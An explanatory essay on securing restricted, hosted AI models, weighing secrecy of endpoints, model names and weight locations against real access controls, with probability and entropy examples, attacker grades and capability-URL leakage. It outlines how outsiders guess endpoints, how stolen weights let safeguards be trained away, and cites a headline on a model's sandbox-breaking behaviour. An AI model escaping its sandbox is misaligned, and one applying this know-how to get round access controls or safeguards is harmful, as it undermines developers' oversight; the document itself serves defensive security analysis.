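# Secrecy and access control in protecting restricted AI models

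## Restricted models and what has to be protected

A restricted AI model is one that its developer offers only to selected organisations or users. The developer keeps the model on machines it owns or rents, and customers send it requests over a network. One way developers protect such a model, sometimes as a deliberate policy and sometimes only out of habit, is to keep outsiders from learning where it is, what its network address is and who helps to run it. How much this secrecy can achieve depends on what there is to steal, how customers get answers from a remote machine, and who knows the model's location anyway.

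### Weights, hosting and the reasons for restriction

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The model uses them to process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Anyone with the weights file can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) repeated estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These figures are two years old and newer models have long since overtaken both, but the gap between training and running costs explains why anyone would want the weights.

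Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. Bengio and colleagues describe a range from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, code and data anyone may download. The middle of that range is hosted access, in which people use the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's machines. A restricted model is usually hosted this way for a small number of customers.

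OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, starting with smaller versions and releasing the full one in November. Anthropic had a more concrete worry when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. An attacker could use that flaw to crash a machine by connecting to it. The model's ability to find vulnerabilities could help attackers as well as the people who repair such flaws, and Anthropic said it still had to develop safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. It therefore limited access to eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

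The restricted product need not be a separate model. Anthropic's page about a successor model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos 5.2 (for vetted organisations) and Fable 5.2 (for the public) as the same underlying model with different safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are programs that inspect text for signs of danger. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, and that a different model answers instead. Anthropic is therefore restricting how the public can use the weights, and a thief who copied the weights behind the public product would presumably have the restricted one as well.

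### One request, from user to answer

Suppose a company makes water pump controllers, and an AI provider has given it permission to use a restricted model named heron-2. (The company and the model are both invented.) One of the company's engineers wants the model to look for flaws in some code.

The engineer's program sends the code to an endpoint, the network address where a running model accepts requests. Many models may share one endpoint, so the request includes a model identifier, the name of the intended model, which here is heron-2. It also includes a credential, which proves who is asking. This could be a password or a signed token, but here it is a long random key that the provider issued to the pump company.

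The provider's server now makes two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request by checking whether the key is genuine and whose it is. Authorization determines whether that party may do what the request asks, in this case whether the pump company may use heron-2. A careful provider sets authorization to default deny, so the server refuses every request unless a permission explicitly allows it.

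If both checks succeed, a classifier may inspect the engineer's text. The server then passes the text to machines that have the weights loaded in memory, and the model produces its answer token by token. Another classifier may inspect the answer before the server sends it back and logs the exchange. The engineer receives a few pages of text, and the weights stay on the machines that ran the model.

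Now suppose that a student with an ordinary paid account at the same provider also requests the restricted model. The student's key is genuine, so authentication succeeds. The student already knows the endpoint from using an older model, heron-1, and can easily guess the name heron-2. Only an authorization check can now stop the request. If the provider skipped that check because nobody outside knew the name, it was using the name as a key, and the name is a bad key because it is short, guessable and the same for every customer. Such a guess is plausible, since in April 2026 outsiders reportedly guessed where Claude Mythos Preview was.

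### Using a model and possessing its weights

The student could at worst have used heron-2 without permission. Copying its weights would be a different harm, requiring different defences. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans. They propose countering misuse through the intended interface with monitoring, models trained to refuse harmful requests, and access for vetted users only. To counter theft, they propose securing the weights themselves, including limiting how many people can reach them without anyone else's agreement.

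When someone uses a model without authorisation, the provider still controls the servers it runs on. The provider can cancel the credential, close the account or take the endpoint offline, and every request passes through whatever classifiers and logs it has in place. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for its Mythos models for 30 days by default. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, the company says these records help it detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms.

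These protections are weaker than they appear when the model is restricted. Vetted customers want the dangerous capabilities, so the provider relaxes the safeguards for them; iTnews reports that Anthropic lifted some of the public version's safeguards in Mythos 5. An intruder who gets into the restricted service therefore faces fewer obstacles than a member of the public using the ordinary one. Logs also have gaps, because Anthropic lets some eligible security customers keep an arrangement under which it retains no data. Cutting off an intruder's access doesn't take back what the model has already provided, such as a working attack on a hospital's software.

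A patient intruder can also collect a large number of answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Help Net Security lists it among the things Anthropic is trying to prevent. An imitation gives the intruder less than the original model would, but it means that heavy unauthorised use can cause a lasting loss.

Someone who steals the weights no longer needs the provider to run the model. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), states that a stolen weight file confers "immediate, deployable capability" without further research.

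The best evidence on what happens after a model's weights are stolen comes from models whose developers published the weights on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can recall such weights. A website can take the file down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. Users can strip out the safeguards by training the model a little further, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. All of this should also hold for stolen weights, except that a thief may prefer to keep them private, and the developer might then not learn of the loss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that someone who tricks a hosted model with clever prompts gets unsafe behaviour for a while, whereas someone who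 holds the weights can make a fully unconstrained copy.

The size of these models offers some protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that exploiting a frontier model takes substantial computing power, which favours well-resourced actors. Someone without that computing power could do little with several terabytes of stolen weights, but could still post them online for people who have it.

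### Deployment details and the people who know them

Deployment details are facts about how a developer runs a model. They do not include weights or credentials, and knowing one does not by itself give an intruder access, but it helps the intruder decide where to attack. The table lists the main details and the people who need them for their work.

| Deployment detail | Who has to know it | Harm it mainly bears on |
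|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and name | Staff, customers, many vendors | Unauthorised use |
| Model identifier | Staff who run the service, customers' programmers, cloud platforms that resell access | Unauthorised use |
| Endpoint | The same people, and every program they write to call the model | Unauthorised use |
| Storage location of the weights | A small infrastructure team, the cloud provider that rents out the storage | Loss of the weights |
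| Data centre | Infrastructure staff, the building's operator, hardware suppliers | Loss of the weights |
| Names of vendors | Purchasing and security staff, the vendors and their employees | Both |
| Security settings | Security staff, outside auditors, the cloud provider for the part it runs | Both |

Among customers alone, many people need a working endpoint and identifier for a restricted model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported roughly 50 initial partners with access to Mythos Preview and announced about 150 more, and an organisation of any size will have several people who write programs that call the model. Anthropic had also announced publicly that the model would be available through its own interface and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

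Cloud providers know more than customers do, since a developer that rents machines keeps its weights on the provider's equipment. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models, lists this as a risk because many tenants share such systems. Vendors are harder to generalise about. A contractor who tests a model before release may work in a vendor environment (the systems through which an outside firm works with a developer's models) and learn identifiers and endpoints there long before any customer does. RAND includes vendors with access to information among the routes attackers could use to reach weights.

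Some of these facts are much harder to keep secret than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote about a different sort of secret, the research techniques behind AI models, but the properties they use to judge one also apply here: its size, how many people need it, where it is written down, and whether outsiders can detect it by watching the system. An endpoint is hard to protect on all four counts. It is a line of text short enough to read out over the telephone, hundreds of people may need it, it appears in configuration files and manuals, and a stranger can test a guess by sending a request and checking the response. The storage location of the weights is just as short, but few people need it and customers don't have to include it in their requests.

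The weights, by contrast, are too large to disclose in conversation. RAND assumes that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

### The intruders and what they already know

RAND sorts attacks into five grades by the people, money and time behind them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale. The scale does not cover how much each kind of intruder knows at the start, which is what matters for secrecy.

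The least capable attacker is the hobbyist, who has some skill, several days and up to $1,000. The hobbyist knows what the developer has published, which may include the model's name, its partners and its cloud platforms. A subscription provides a genuine credential and the manuals for the ordinary models, which show the provider's naming conventions. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even a hobbyist could feasibly attack research secrets by using exposed credentials, exploiting faulty settings or tricking staff. These attacks depend mostly on the defender's mistakes.

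A criminal group has about ten experienced professionals, several months and a budget of up to $1 million. It can steal a customer's credentials or break into a vendor's email, so a developer should expect it to know the endpoints, identifiers and vendors' names, though it may still have to search for the weights.

Insiders share a grade with criminal groups because defending against either costs about the same, but the two differ greatly in what they know. An employee or contractor may already know the endpoint, the storage location and the security settings from daily work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that people with privileged access may misuse a model or copy its weights. When workers leave, the company can cancel all their credentials, but they will still remember the addresses.

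States are the most capable attackers. An ordinary operation by a leading state involves the equivalent of 100 specialists working for a year and up to $10 million. A top-priority operation involves 1,000 people over several years and up to $1 billion. States can also intercept communications and get their own people hired by the developer. A developer that worries about states should assume they know, or can learn, everything in the table.

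Restriction may still help a little against outsiders, however capable they are. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* judges that stealing a model that a company uses only internally is likely no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and possibly harder. The likely reason is that fewer machines and people handle the internal model, so there are fewer ways to get to it. This advantage would remain even if everyone knew where those ways in were.

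For each fact in the table, a developer can ask what would happen if each kind of intruder learned it. Some intruders already know some of the facts. Which of these facts may the security of a restricted model depend on?

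## The arguments for and against relying on secrecy

Nineteenth-century designers of military ciphers decided to depend on the secrecy of the key alone and assume that the enemy knows the rest. Computer security has largely adopted this principle. If the owner of a restricted model applied it strictly, they would rely only on keeping credentials secret and plan as if every deployment detail were public.

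### Kerckhoffs's principle and its descendants

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, which set out six rules for military ciphers. Armies were sending orders by telegraph and needed field ciphers that did not require large codebooks, which the enemy could capture. His second rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher must not require secrecy and must do no harm if the enemy captures it. His third was that users must be able to remember the key without notes and change it when they like. The second rule depends on the third, since an army can tolerate losing a cipher machine only if it can set a new key on all the others.

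In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin later passed on a blunter version from a former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre, who said the standard assumption there was that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of open design, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Outsiders can then review it without endangering anyone. The US standards agency NIST likewise advises in its *Guide to General Server Security* (2008) that a system's security should not depend on keeping its implementation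 or components secret.

None of these writers forbids keeping a design secret. Governments often keep the ciphers they use for classified material secret, and may still build them to survive disclosure. The mistake, usually called security through obscurity, is to depend on that secrecy. Kerckhoffs and his successors were thinking of ciphers and programs, and a network address isn't a design, so each reason behind the principle needs checking before it counts against a hidden address.

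### The case against relying on a hidden address

The first reason is the difficulty of replacing a secret after it leaks. The owner of a leaked key can issue a new one, but the owner of a leaked design has to invent, test and distribute another. An endpoint falls between the two. The provider can move the service to a new address fairly quickly, but every customer then has to change its programs. The people who knew the old address also have to learn the new one, so whoever leaked the first can leak the second. A data centre is much more like a design, since owners don't move one because its location has become public.

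A secret is also more likely to leak when more people hold it. Suppose a service has 200 customer organisations, about as many as Anthropic announced for Mythos Preview, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the endpoint's address in a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one customer leaks it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If each customer were equally likely to leak its access key, about two keys would leak a year on average. Each leaked key would open only one customer's access, and the provider could cancel it, whereas one leaked address would be enough to let in every attacker who learned it.

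Pavlovic (2011) explains in *Gaming security by obscurity* that a DVD has to carry its own decryption key to be playable, so its copy protection depends on viewers not knowing where to look. Most viewers never looked, but skilled ones reverse-engineered the system, and film companies responded with new obstacles and lawsuits. A hosted model's endpoint has a similar weakness, because every program that calls the model has to contain it.

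An owner may also not notice that someone has stolen a secret. In a mailing-list debate about whether computer security differs in principle from physical security, Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, argued that you know if someone has stolen your chair but may not know if someone has hacked you today. An intruder who copies an endpoint from a contractor's notes leaves the notes in place. A thief can also copy a key without removing the original, but has to present the key to use it, and the provider can notice the pump company's key arriving from an unfamiliar country. If someone has only learned the address, the provider cannot use the address to tell their requests from anyone else's.

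The best-known objection to secret designs is that fewer outsiders test them. In one of many examples, the ciphers in TETRA, a radio system that police forces use, stayed secret for decades until the researchers Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels published flaws in them in 2023. But such cases are anecdotes, and nobody can know what would have happened if the design had been public from the start. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, acknowledge that the security community's view rests more on collective experience than on formal evidence, and they offer what they describe as the first rigorous model of it.

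In the simplest version of their model, two hackers choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and an otherwise identical closed one, which costs *k*. A good hacker reports any flaw so the owner can fix it, and a bad hacker exploits it. Whoever finds a flaw first wins, and skill improves the odds. Winning is worth *V*<sub>G</sub> to a good hacker and a larger amount, *V*<sub>B</sub>, to a bad one, because theft and extortion usually pay better than reputation and the rewards companies offer for bug reports.

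The closed system can be attractive because fewer rivals are searching it. If *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>O</sub> are a hacker's chances of winning in the closed and open systems, the hacker chooses the closed one only when

*V* × (*p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>O</sub>) > *k*.

Suppose that the cost of getting into the closed system, *k*, is 1, that winning is worth 2 to a good hacker and 10 to a bad one, and that the closed system would raise either hacker's chance of winning by 0.3. The good hacker would gain 0.6, which is less than the cost, and so stays with the open system and never reports the closed system's flaw. The bad hacker would gain 3, which is more than the cost, and so gets in and exploits the flaw.

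Park and Park then extend the model to many hackers and many systems. If there are enough hackers, and bad hackers are more likely than good ones to expect very large rewards, a bad hacker is more likely to find the first flaw in each closed system than in any open one. The number of hackers needn't be huge, since if five on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is under 1 per cent.

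In the two-hacker version, the result can fail when examining the closed system costs more than half of what a bad hacker would gain, because everyone may then leave the system alone. Hiding a restricted model's address is unlikely to make examining it that costly, because finding an address costs very little compared with what the states in RAND's top grade can spend.

A more serious difficulty is that the model concerns flaws, which owners can fix after someone reports them. If a developer published the address where it stores its weights, well-meaning researchers would find nothing to repair, and they couldn't lawfully try to break in. Park and Park's idea of openness is also broader than publication, and includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for their findings. A single owner can do both, and can give its chosen testers details that it withholds from everyone else.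 The argument therefore counts heavily against keeping access-control software from all outside review, and much less against withholding an address.

Secrecy can also affect the owner's behaviour. Park and Park cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who complained in 2004 that software companies had denied their bugs and left them unfixed until publication became routine. The invented provider of heron-2 would have made a similar mistake by skipping its authorization check. Hiding an address does little damage in itself, but the most practical objection to it is probably that it can make a missing control seem tolerable.

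### What secrecy can add

Defenders of secrecy accept most of this, but they argue that hiding things can still delay or expose attackers, as long as the rest of the defence works.

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy and programmers distrust it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), he compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less likely to catch the second, who has heard about it. A hidden defence is less useful when attackers can try repeatedly, learn a lot from each attempt and tell each other what they learn. Attackers on computer networks can usually do all three. Swire reported that the US military's computers were already coming under attack more than 10,000 times a month.

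A defender can change the hidden defenses unpredictably between attacks, so that what an attacker learned from earlier attempts no longer helps. Swire recommends doing this whenever the benefit exceeds the burden, but he admits that the burden often falls on legitimate users. Having to replace a password every 90 days is a familiar example. If a hosted model had 200 customers, moving its endpoint every week would cause them considerable trouble, and an attacker who was reading one customer's email would still receive the new address.

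Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, bases the decision to disclose on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Open-source programmers assume that it helps attackers little and defenders a lot, so they publish. Military planners assume the opposite. A commander knows who the defenders are, can inform them privately and can order them to repair a weakness, so publication would give them little extra help.

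A restricted model looks more like the military case than like open-source software. It has one owner, who can identify every customer, warn them all in private and change the servers without asking anyone. The owner therefore has a fair argument for keeping some details secret, such as where the weights are. The military comparison is weaker for the endpoint, because strangers can test guesses against it with almost no effort or risk. Searching for the weights is harder if they are stored on a private network, because an intruder has to break into that network first and risks discovery with every further step.

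How well secrecy works also depends on the attacker. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many intruders follow a script they don't understand and give up when a step fails. Secrecy can stop these intruders. Against a determined and well-funded enemy, Swire advises assuming that there is "no security in obscurity". That is also the safer assumption for a model that foreign intelligence services want.

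There is some evidence that withholding information slows attackers down. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure and found that full disclosure sped up the attacks. Limiting disclosure therefore gives the software's maker more time to fix the flaw. When a model is protected only by a hidden address, the delay is useful only if the owner uses it to build the access checks that should have been there from the start.

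Whether a delay is long enough also depends on how long the secret matters. Kerckhoffs thought that tactical messages were worth reading for only a few hours, so a day's delay could protect them completely. An unauthorised user of a hosted model may lose interest once a better model is public, and the same may eventually be true of stolen weights, but in both cases the protection would need to last for months or longer.

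It can be hard to estimate how long secrecy will delay attackers. In Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that it is harder than Swire allowed to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. An owner who underestimates this will make bad decisions, believing that attackers need weeks to work out something they could learn sooner. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. He also accepted that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers need only enough to get started and can find the rest by trying things, which describes someone probing an endpoint fairly well.

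Pavlovic defends secrecy on different grounds. He objects to the usual assumption that attackers may probe a system as much as they like while the system learns nothing about them. To show how this hurts the defender, he describes a game on a map. Each player holds a territory with a border of fixed length and spreads a fixed amount of force along it. A player can see the opponent's next move only at points on a straight line between two places that the player controls.

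A defender who retreats behind a small perimeter sees almost nothing outside it. The attacker can find the weakest point, force the defender back there, and repeat this until the defender can no longer protect what is inside. The defender does better to let the attacker into a limited area that the defender can monitor closely, because the intrusion reveals information about what the attacker will do next. An attacker needs only one gap to get in, but once inside has to hide every sign of the intrusion, since the defender needs only one to detect it.

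Pavlovic calls this a toy model. It assumes that the attacker falls for every decoy and that the defender can give up some territory safely. The second assumption fits hosted access better than stored weights, because a provider can offer an intruder something worthless to attack but can't risk letting anyone near the real weights file.

A provider could, for example, set up nine fake model identifiers that no customer has any reason to use. An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to these nine and the real one, and tries them in random order, has a 90 per cent chance of trying a fake first. The provider then knows that someone is searching. If the request came with a valid credential, the provider also knows whose account it was, though the cause may be a programmer's typing error. Pavlovic warns that profiling attackers produces false alarms. Keeping the real name secret therefore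 gives the provider a warning that access checks alone do not, but an attacker who got the name from a contractor would not trigger it.

The people running such traps have good reason to keep them secret. Swire makes the same exception for surveillance in general, because an attacker who walks past a hidden camera usually doesn't discover it, as he would a pit he fell into. He therefore expects secrecy about monitoring to survive repeated attacks much better than secrecy about barriers.

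Owners may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely separate. A developer that won't name its data-centre suppliers may be protecting the model's weights, its bargaining position, or both. The commercial reason is legitimate, but it shouldn't count as evidence that secrecy makes the model safer.

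### Multiplying two chances

A small calculation shows what a hidden location is worth. Suppose that one attacker sets out to reach a restricted model within a year. The attacker has to find it and then get past its controls, so

chance of breach = chance of finding the model × chance of passing its controls once found.

In an invented example, an attacker has a 0.1 chance of finding the model and, after finding it, a 0.01 chance of passing the access controls. The chance of doing both is 0.001. It rises to 0.01 if the location leaks, or to 0.1 if the location stays secret but the controls don't work.

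| | Location still hidden (0.1) | Location known (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Working controls (0.01) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| No working controls (1) | 0.1 | 1 |

Hiding the location cuts the risk of a breach by a factor of ten in both rows, which is the best short argument for secrecy as an extra layer. But a leak raises the risk much more when the owner has no working controls: from 10 per cent to certainty, compared with 0.1 to 1 per cent when the controls work. Without controls, the owner also may not know that the location has leaked.

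The owner can estimate the chance that an attacker gets past the access controls more confidently than the chance that an attacker finds the model. It can hire people to attack the controls, count how often they succeed and fix the weaknesses they exploited. It can also hire people to look for the model, but their failure would be little evidence about whether a former contractor remembers where it is. The chance of someone finding the model also tends to rise over time, as more people learn its location.

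More attackers increase the risk of a breach, especially if they talk to each other. With 20 independent attackers, each with a 0.1 chance of finding the model, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If they keep their discoveries to themselves and the controls work, the chance that any of them gets in is only about 2 per cent. If the first to find the model tells the rest, all 20 can try the controls, and the chance rises to about 16 per cent. This eightfold increase illustrates Swire's point about communication between attackers.

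Multiplying the chance that an attacker finds a hidden model by the chance that an attacker gets past its access controls can give the wrong risk of a breach. The second chance must be calculated only for attackers who find the model, and they are unlikely to be typical. Suppose that ten of 100 attackers are professionals, and that all the professionals find the model but none of the amateurs do. A professional gets past the controls one time in ten, and an amateur never does. Averaged over all 100 attackers, the chance of finding the model is 0.1 and the chance of passing the controls is 0.01. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of 0.001 per attacker, but the ten professionals produce one breach on average, so the actual risk is 0.01. Hiding the model did not reduce the risk in this example, because it kept out only amateurs, whom the controls would have stopped anyway.

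An insider is the extreme case. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the attacker has recruited a contractor who knows the location and holds a working credential. With the contractor's help, the attacker is certain to succeed. Without it, the earlier figure of 0.001 applies. The total probability is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the figure from simple multiplication. Perfect secrecy towards outsiders would reduce it only to 0.01. Limiting the contractor's credential so that it worked for the attacker only one time in ten would reduce it to about 0.002.

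A thief can get both an endpoint and its key without recruiting a contractor. Programmers often keep the two in the same configuration file, so copying one laptop can be enough. Because a single theft can defeat both layers of protection, the chance that both fail is higher than the product of their separate chances of failing.

The benefit of secrecy has to be estimated separately for unauthorised use and for loss of the weights. An attacker's chance of learning the endpoint may be close to 1 from the start, because so many people know it. Hiding the weights may reduce the risk by more, but nobody can measure that reduction and the loss of the weights is permanent, so an owner should be less willing to rely on secrecy there.

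### Passwords and other secrets

If relying on secrecy is a mistake, why is it acceptable to rely on a password, which is also a secret?

Pavlovic asks why an owner can hide a key but not a program, when both are strings of bits inside a computer. He answers that encrypted data only has to be unreadable to anyone without the key, while a disguised program also has to run properly. Theorists have proved that some programs inevitably reveal their code when they run. Similarly, an endpoint can't stay undetectable while answering customers.

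Pavlovic sees some promise in another kind of obscurity. An attack can be easy to run but very hard to invent, and he suggests designing systems so that inventing an attack takes great ingenuity. He offers no working system of this sort, and this approach would do little to protect a hidden endpoint, since guessing an address takes hardly any ingenuity.

Everyone in this debate accepts that some things should be secret. Kerckhoffs wanted the key kept secret, and Swire exempts passwords and keys from his arguments for openness. Whether a secret is a good one depends on four properties.

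A good secret is unpredictable. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a billion every second would need around 10²² years to try them all. People choose model names so that customers can recognise and remember them, which makes the names easier to guess.

A key has few holders, ideally one. Swire notes that when each user has a separate key, an attacker must start again with each victim, because knowing Bob's key doesn't help in reading messages to Alice. A location that all customers share doesn't create this obstacle.

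The owner of a secret should be able to replace it easily, for the reason Kerckhoffs gave. Its use should also leave a record that identifies the holder, so that the owner has some chance of noticing a theft. This last property is easy to neglect. The provider has to log requests and somebody has to read the logs, and if several people share one key, the record no longer identifies the holder.

| Secret | Unpredictable? | Few holders? | Cheap to replace? | Use traceable to a holder? |
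|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random key issued to one customer | Yes | Yes, if the customer is careful | Yes | Yes, to the customer |
| Password that a whole office shares | Seldom | No | Yes, with some annoyance | Only to the office |
| Model identifier | Seldom | No | Only partly, since the same people learn the new one | No |
| Storage location of the weights | Depends on who named it | Yes | No, if it means moving terabytes and the systems that load them | Only through the credential used with it |

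Some so-called passwords fail these tests. A factory-set password printed in the manual is predictable, known to every buyer and often never changed, so relying on it is security through obscurity. A sufficiently random address can pass the first test. Secret links, which grant access to anyone who has the address, rely on this. A long random link is practically impossible to guess, but people forward links to colleagues and paste them into documents, and the provider can't tell an invited visitor from anyone else who has the link.

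## How hidden locations become known

An outsider can find a hidden system by guessing its location from how its owner names things, scanning the internet for machines that respond, or getting the location from someone who knows it or a record that contains it.

### Guessing from a convention

In the 2000s the CIA ran hundreds of websites that looked like ordinary news and finance pages. An informant who typed the right password into a site's search box could send messages to the agency. But the CIA had put the sites on a few blocks of consecutive internet addresses. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025), a foreign intelligence agency that discovered one site could identify the rest fairly easily, and people died as a result. Outsiders can still reconstruct much of the network. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, counted 885 sites in 2022 and withheld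 the list, while Ciro Santilli has found 472 using web archives and old address records.

Consecutive numbers are an extreme case of a naming convention. Engineers adopt conventions for a good reason, which is that they need to tell from a name what a machine or model is. But a convention also limits what a name can be, and entropy measures how much uncertainty it leaves. If a guesser gives each possible name *i* a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the entropy in bits is

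*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>i</sub>.

When all *N* names are equally likely, this is simply log₂ *N*, so each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities.

Suppose the fictional provider of heron-2 names each unreleased model by combining one of 20 code names, one of five tiers, one of three suffixes and a date within the year. There are 20 × 5 × 3 × 365 = 109,500 possible names, or about 17 bits of entropy. A program that tries ten names a second can test them all in about three hours, and on average will find the right one in half that time.

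Publicity shortens the search. If the provider has announced the code name and the week of launch, only 5 × 3 × 7 = 105 names remain. If it has also announced the tier, 21 remain.

| What the guesser knows | Possible names | Entropy in bits | Time to try all at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convention only | 109,500 | 16.7 | 3 hours |
| Also the code name and launch week | 105 | 6.7 | 11 seconds |
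| Also the tier | 21 | 4.4 | 2 seconds |
| That the name is a random 128-bit string | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 10³⁰ years |

The provider can slow the guessing down, for example by allowing one try a minute. Trying all 109,500 names would then take 76 days, which may be long enough for someone to notice. Trying the 105 names would still take less than two hours, and an attacker with several accounts can divide the work among them.

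These figures assume that every name is equally likely, but people choose some names more often than others. Suppose that half the probability falls on ten favourite names and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 109,490. The entropy is then about 11 bits, the same as for a uniform choice among about 2,000 names. Yet a guesser who starts with the ten favourites has an even chance of success within one second. Because entropy is an average, it can look adequate even when a few names are easy to guess, so a provider assessing its own names should estimate how often the first few guesses would succeed.

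A guesser also needs a way to recognise the right name. Suppose the server tells the student from the earlier example that heron-7 doesn't exist, but that the student's account may not use heron-2. The authorization check blocks the student from using the model, but the student now knows that heron-2 exists. The provider could avoid confirming this by sending the same refusal in both cases.

Someone who doesn't know the naming convention has to search for much longer. If there are 1,000 equally plausible conventions, each allowing 109,500 names, trying every name at ten a second would take about 127 days. A single real name from an older model may reveal the convention and cut the search to about three hours. The people who guessed the location of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly had this kind of help from a breach at the contractor Mercor.

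### Secret links that leak

A provider can prevent guessing by using a random address. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs* sets out advice from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, on secret links, also called capability URLs. Websites use these links for password resets, private calendars and polls, often because the recipient needs no account and can pass the link to a colleague.

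Tennison recommends including a random value with at least 120 bits of entropy. This leaves a comfortable margin even when a service has many valid links and an attacker needs to find only one. With a million valid links, about one guess in 10³⁰ would succeed.

Shortening the link can eliminate this margin. Suppose a link-shortening service gives each link a case-sensitive code of six letters and digits. There are about 57 billion such codes, so if a million are in use, roughly one guess in 57,000 finds a working link. At ten guesses a second, that takes about an hour and a half on average. The original link is as random as before, but an attacker who guesses its short code is redirected to it without having to guess it. Tennison therefore advises against shortening secret links with services whose codes are easier to search than the links themselves.

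Even without a shortener, a secret link leaves copies in many places. Suppose the provider emails the pump company a secret link to a test page for heron-2. The company's email provider now has the link, and so may any backup of the engineer's mailbox. When the engineer opens the link, the browser displays the address, and a colleague may read it during a presentation. The browser also saves the address in its history, and if the engineer synchronises that history between devices, the synchronising service gets a copy too. The web server probably writes the address to a log in plain text.

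The page can also reveal the link. If it loads an image or a script from another site, the browser may send that site the page's address, although most browsers now send only the name of the page's own site by default. A script running on the page can still read the full address. Tennison adds that several browsers send addresses to their makers to check for fraudulent sites, and that a link pasted with a stray space may go to a search engine as a query. A search engine's crawler (a program that collects pages for it) can then follow the link and put the page into public search results.

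None of this requires an attacker to break anything. A password would end up in fewer places, because browsers and servers have long treated passwords as sensitive and don't normally show them on the screen or write them to logs. Software generally cannot distinguish a secret web address from any other.

A leaked link is also awkward to cancel, because if everyone at the pump company uses the same one, cancelling it locks them all out. Tennison suggests issuing a separate link to each person or group, so that the owner can cancel one without disturbing the rest. Separate links have some of the advantages of a customer's own key.

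The W3C's contributors disagreed about whether to give advice on secret links at all. The first draft, from February 2014, warned that web addresses "cannot generally be kept secret". The later guidance says only that nobody is generally required to keep them secret. One response to the draft, *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, accepted that people may sometimes reasonably gamble on a secret address, but considered it a mistake to encourage the practice. If it spread, the makers of browsers and logging software might be pressed to keep every address confidential, which the web was not designed to do.

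Tennison argues that precautions make secret links safe enough for many purposes, but not all. The most useful precaution is probably an expiry time. A password-reset link that works for 15 minutes is nearly useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day, but an attacker who is already reading the victim's email can use it before it expires.

When a link leaks, its expiry stops further unauthorised use if it opens a hosted model, but if it opens the weights, expiry does not affect copies already made. The size of the weights file offers a little protection, since downloading two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours and the link may expire before then. However, some storage services check the expiry time only when a download begins, so a transfer that starts in time may still finish.

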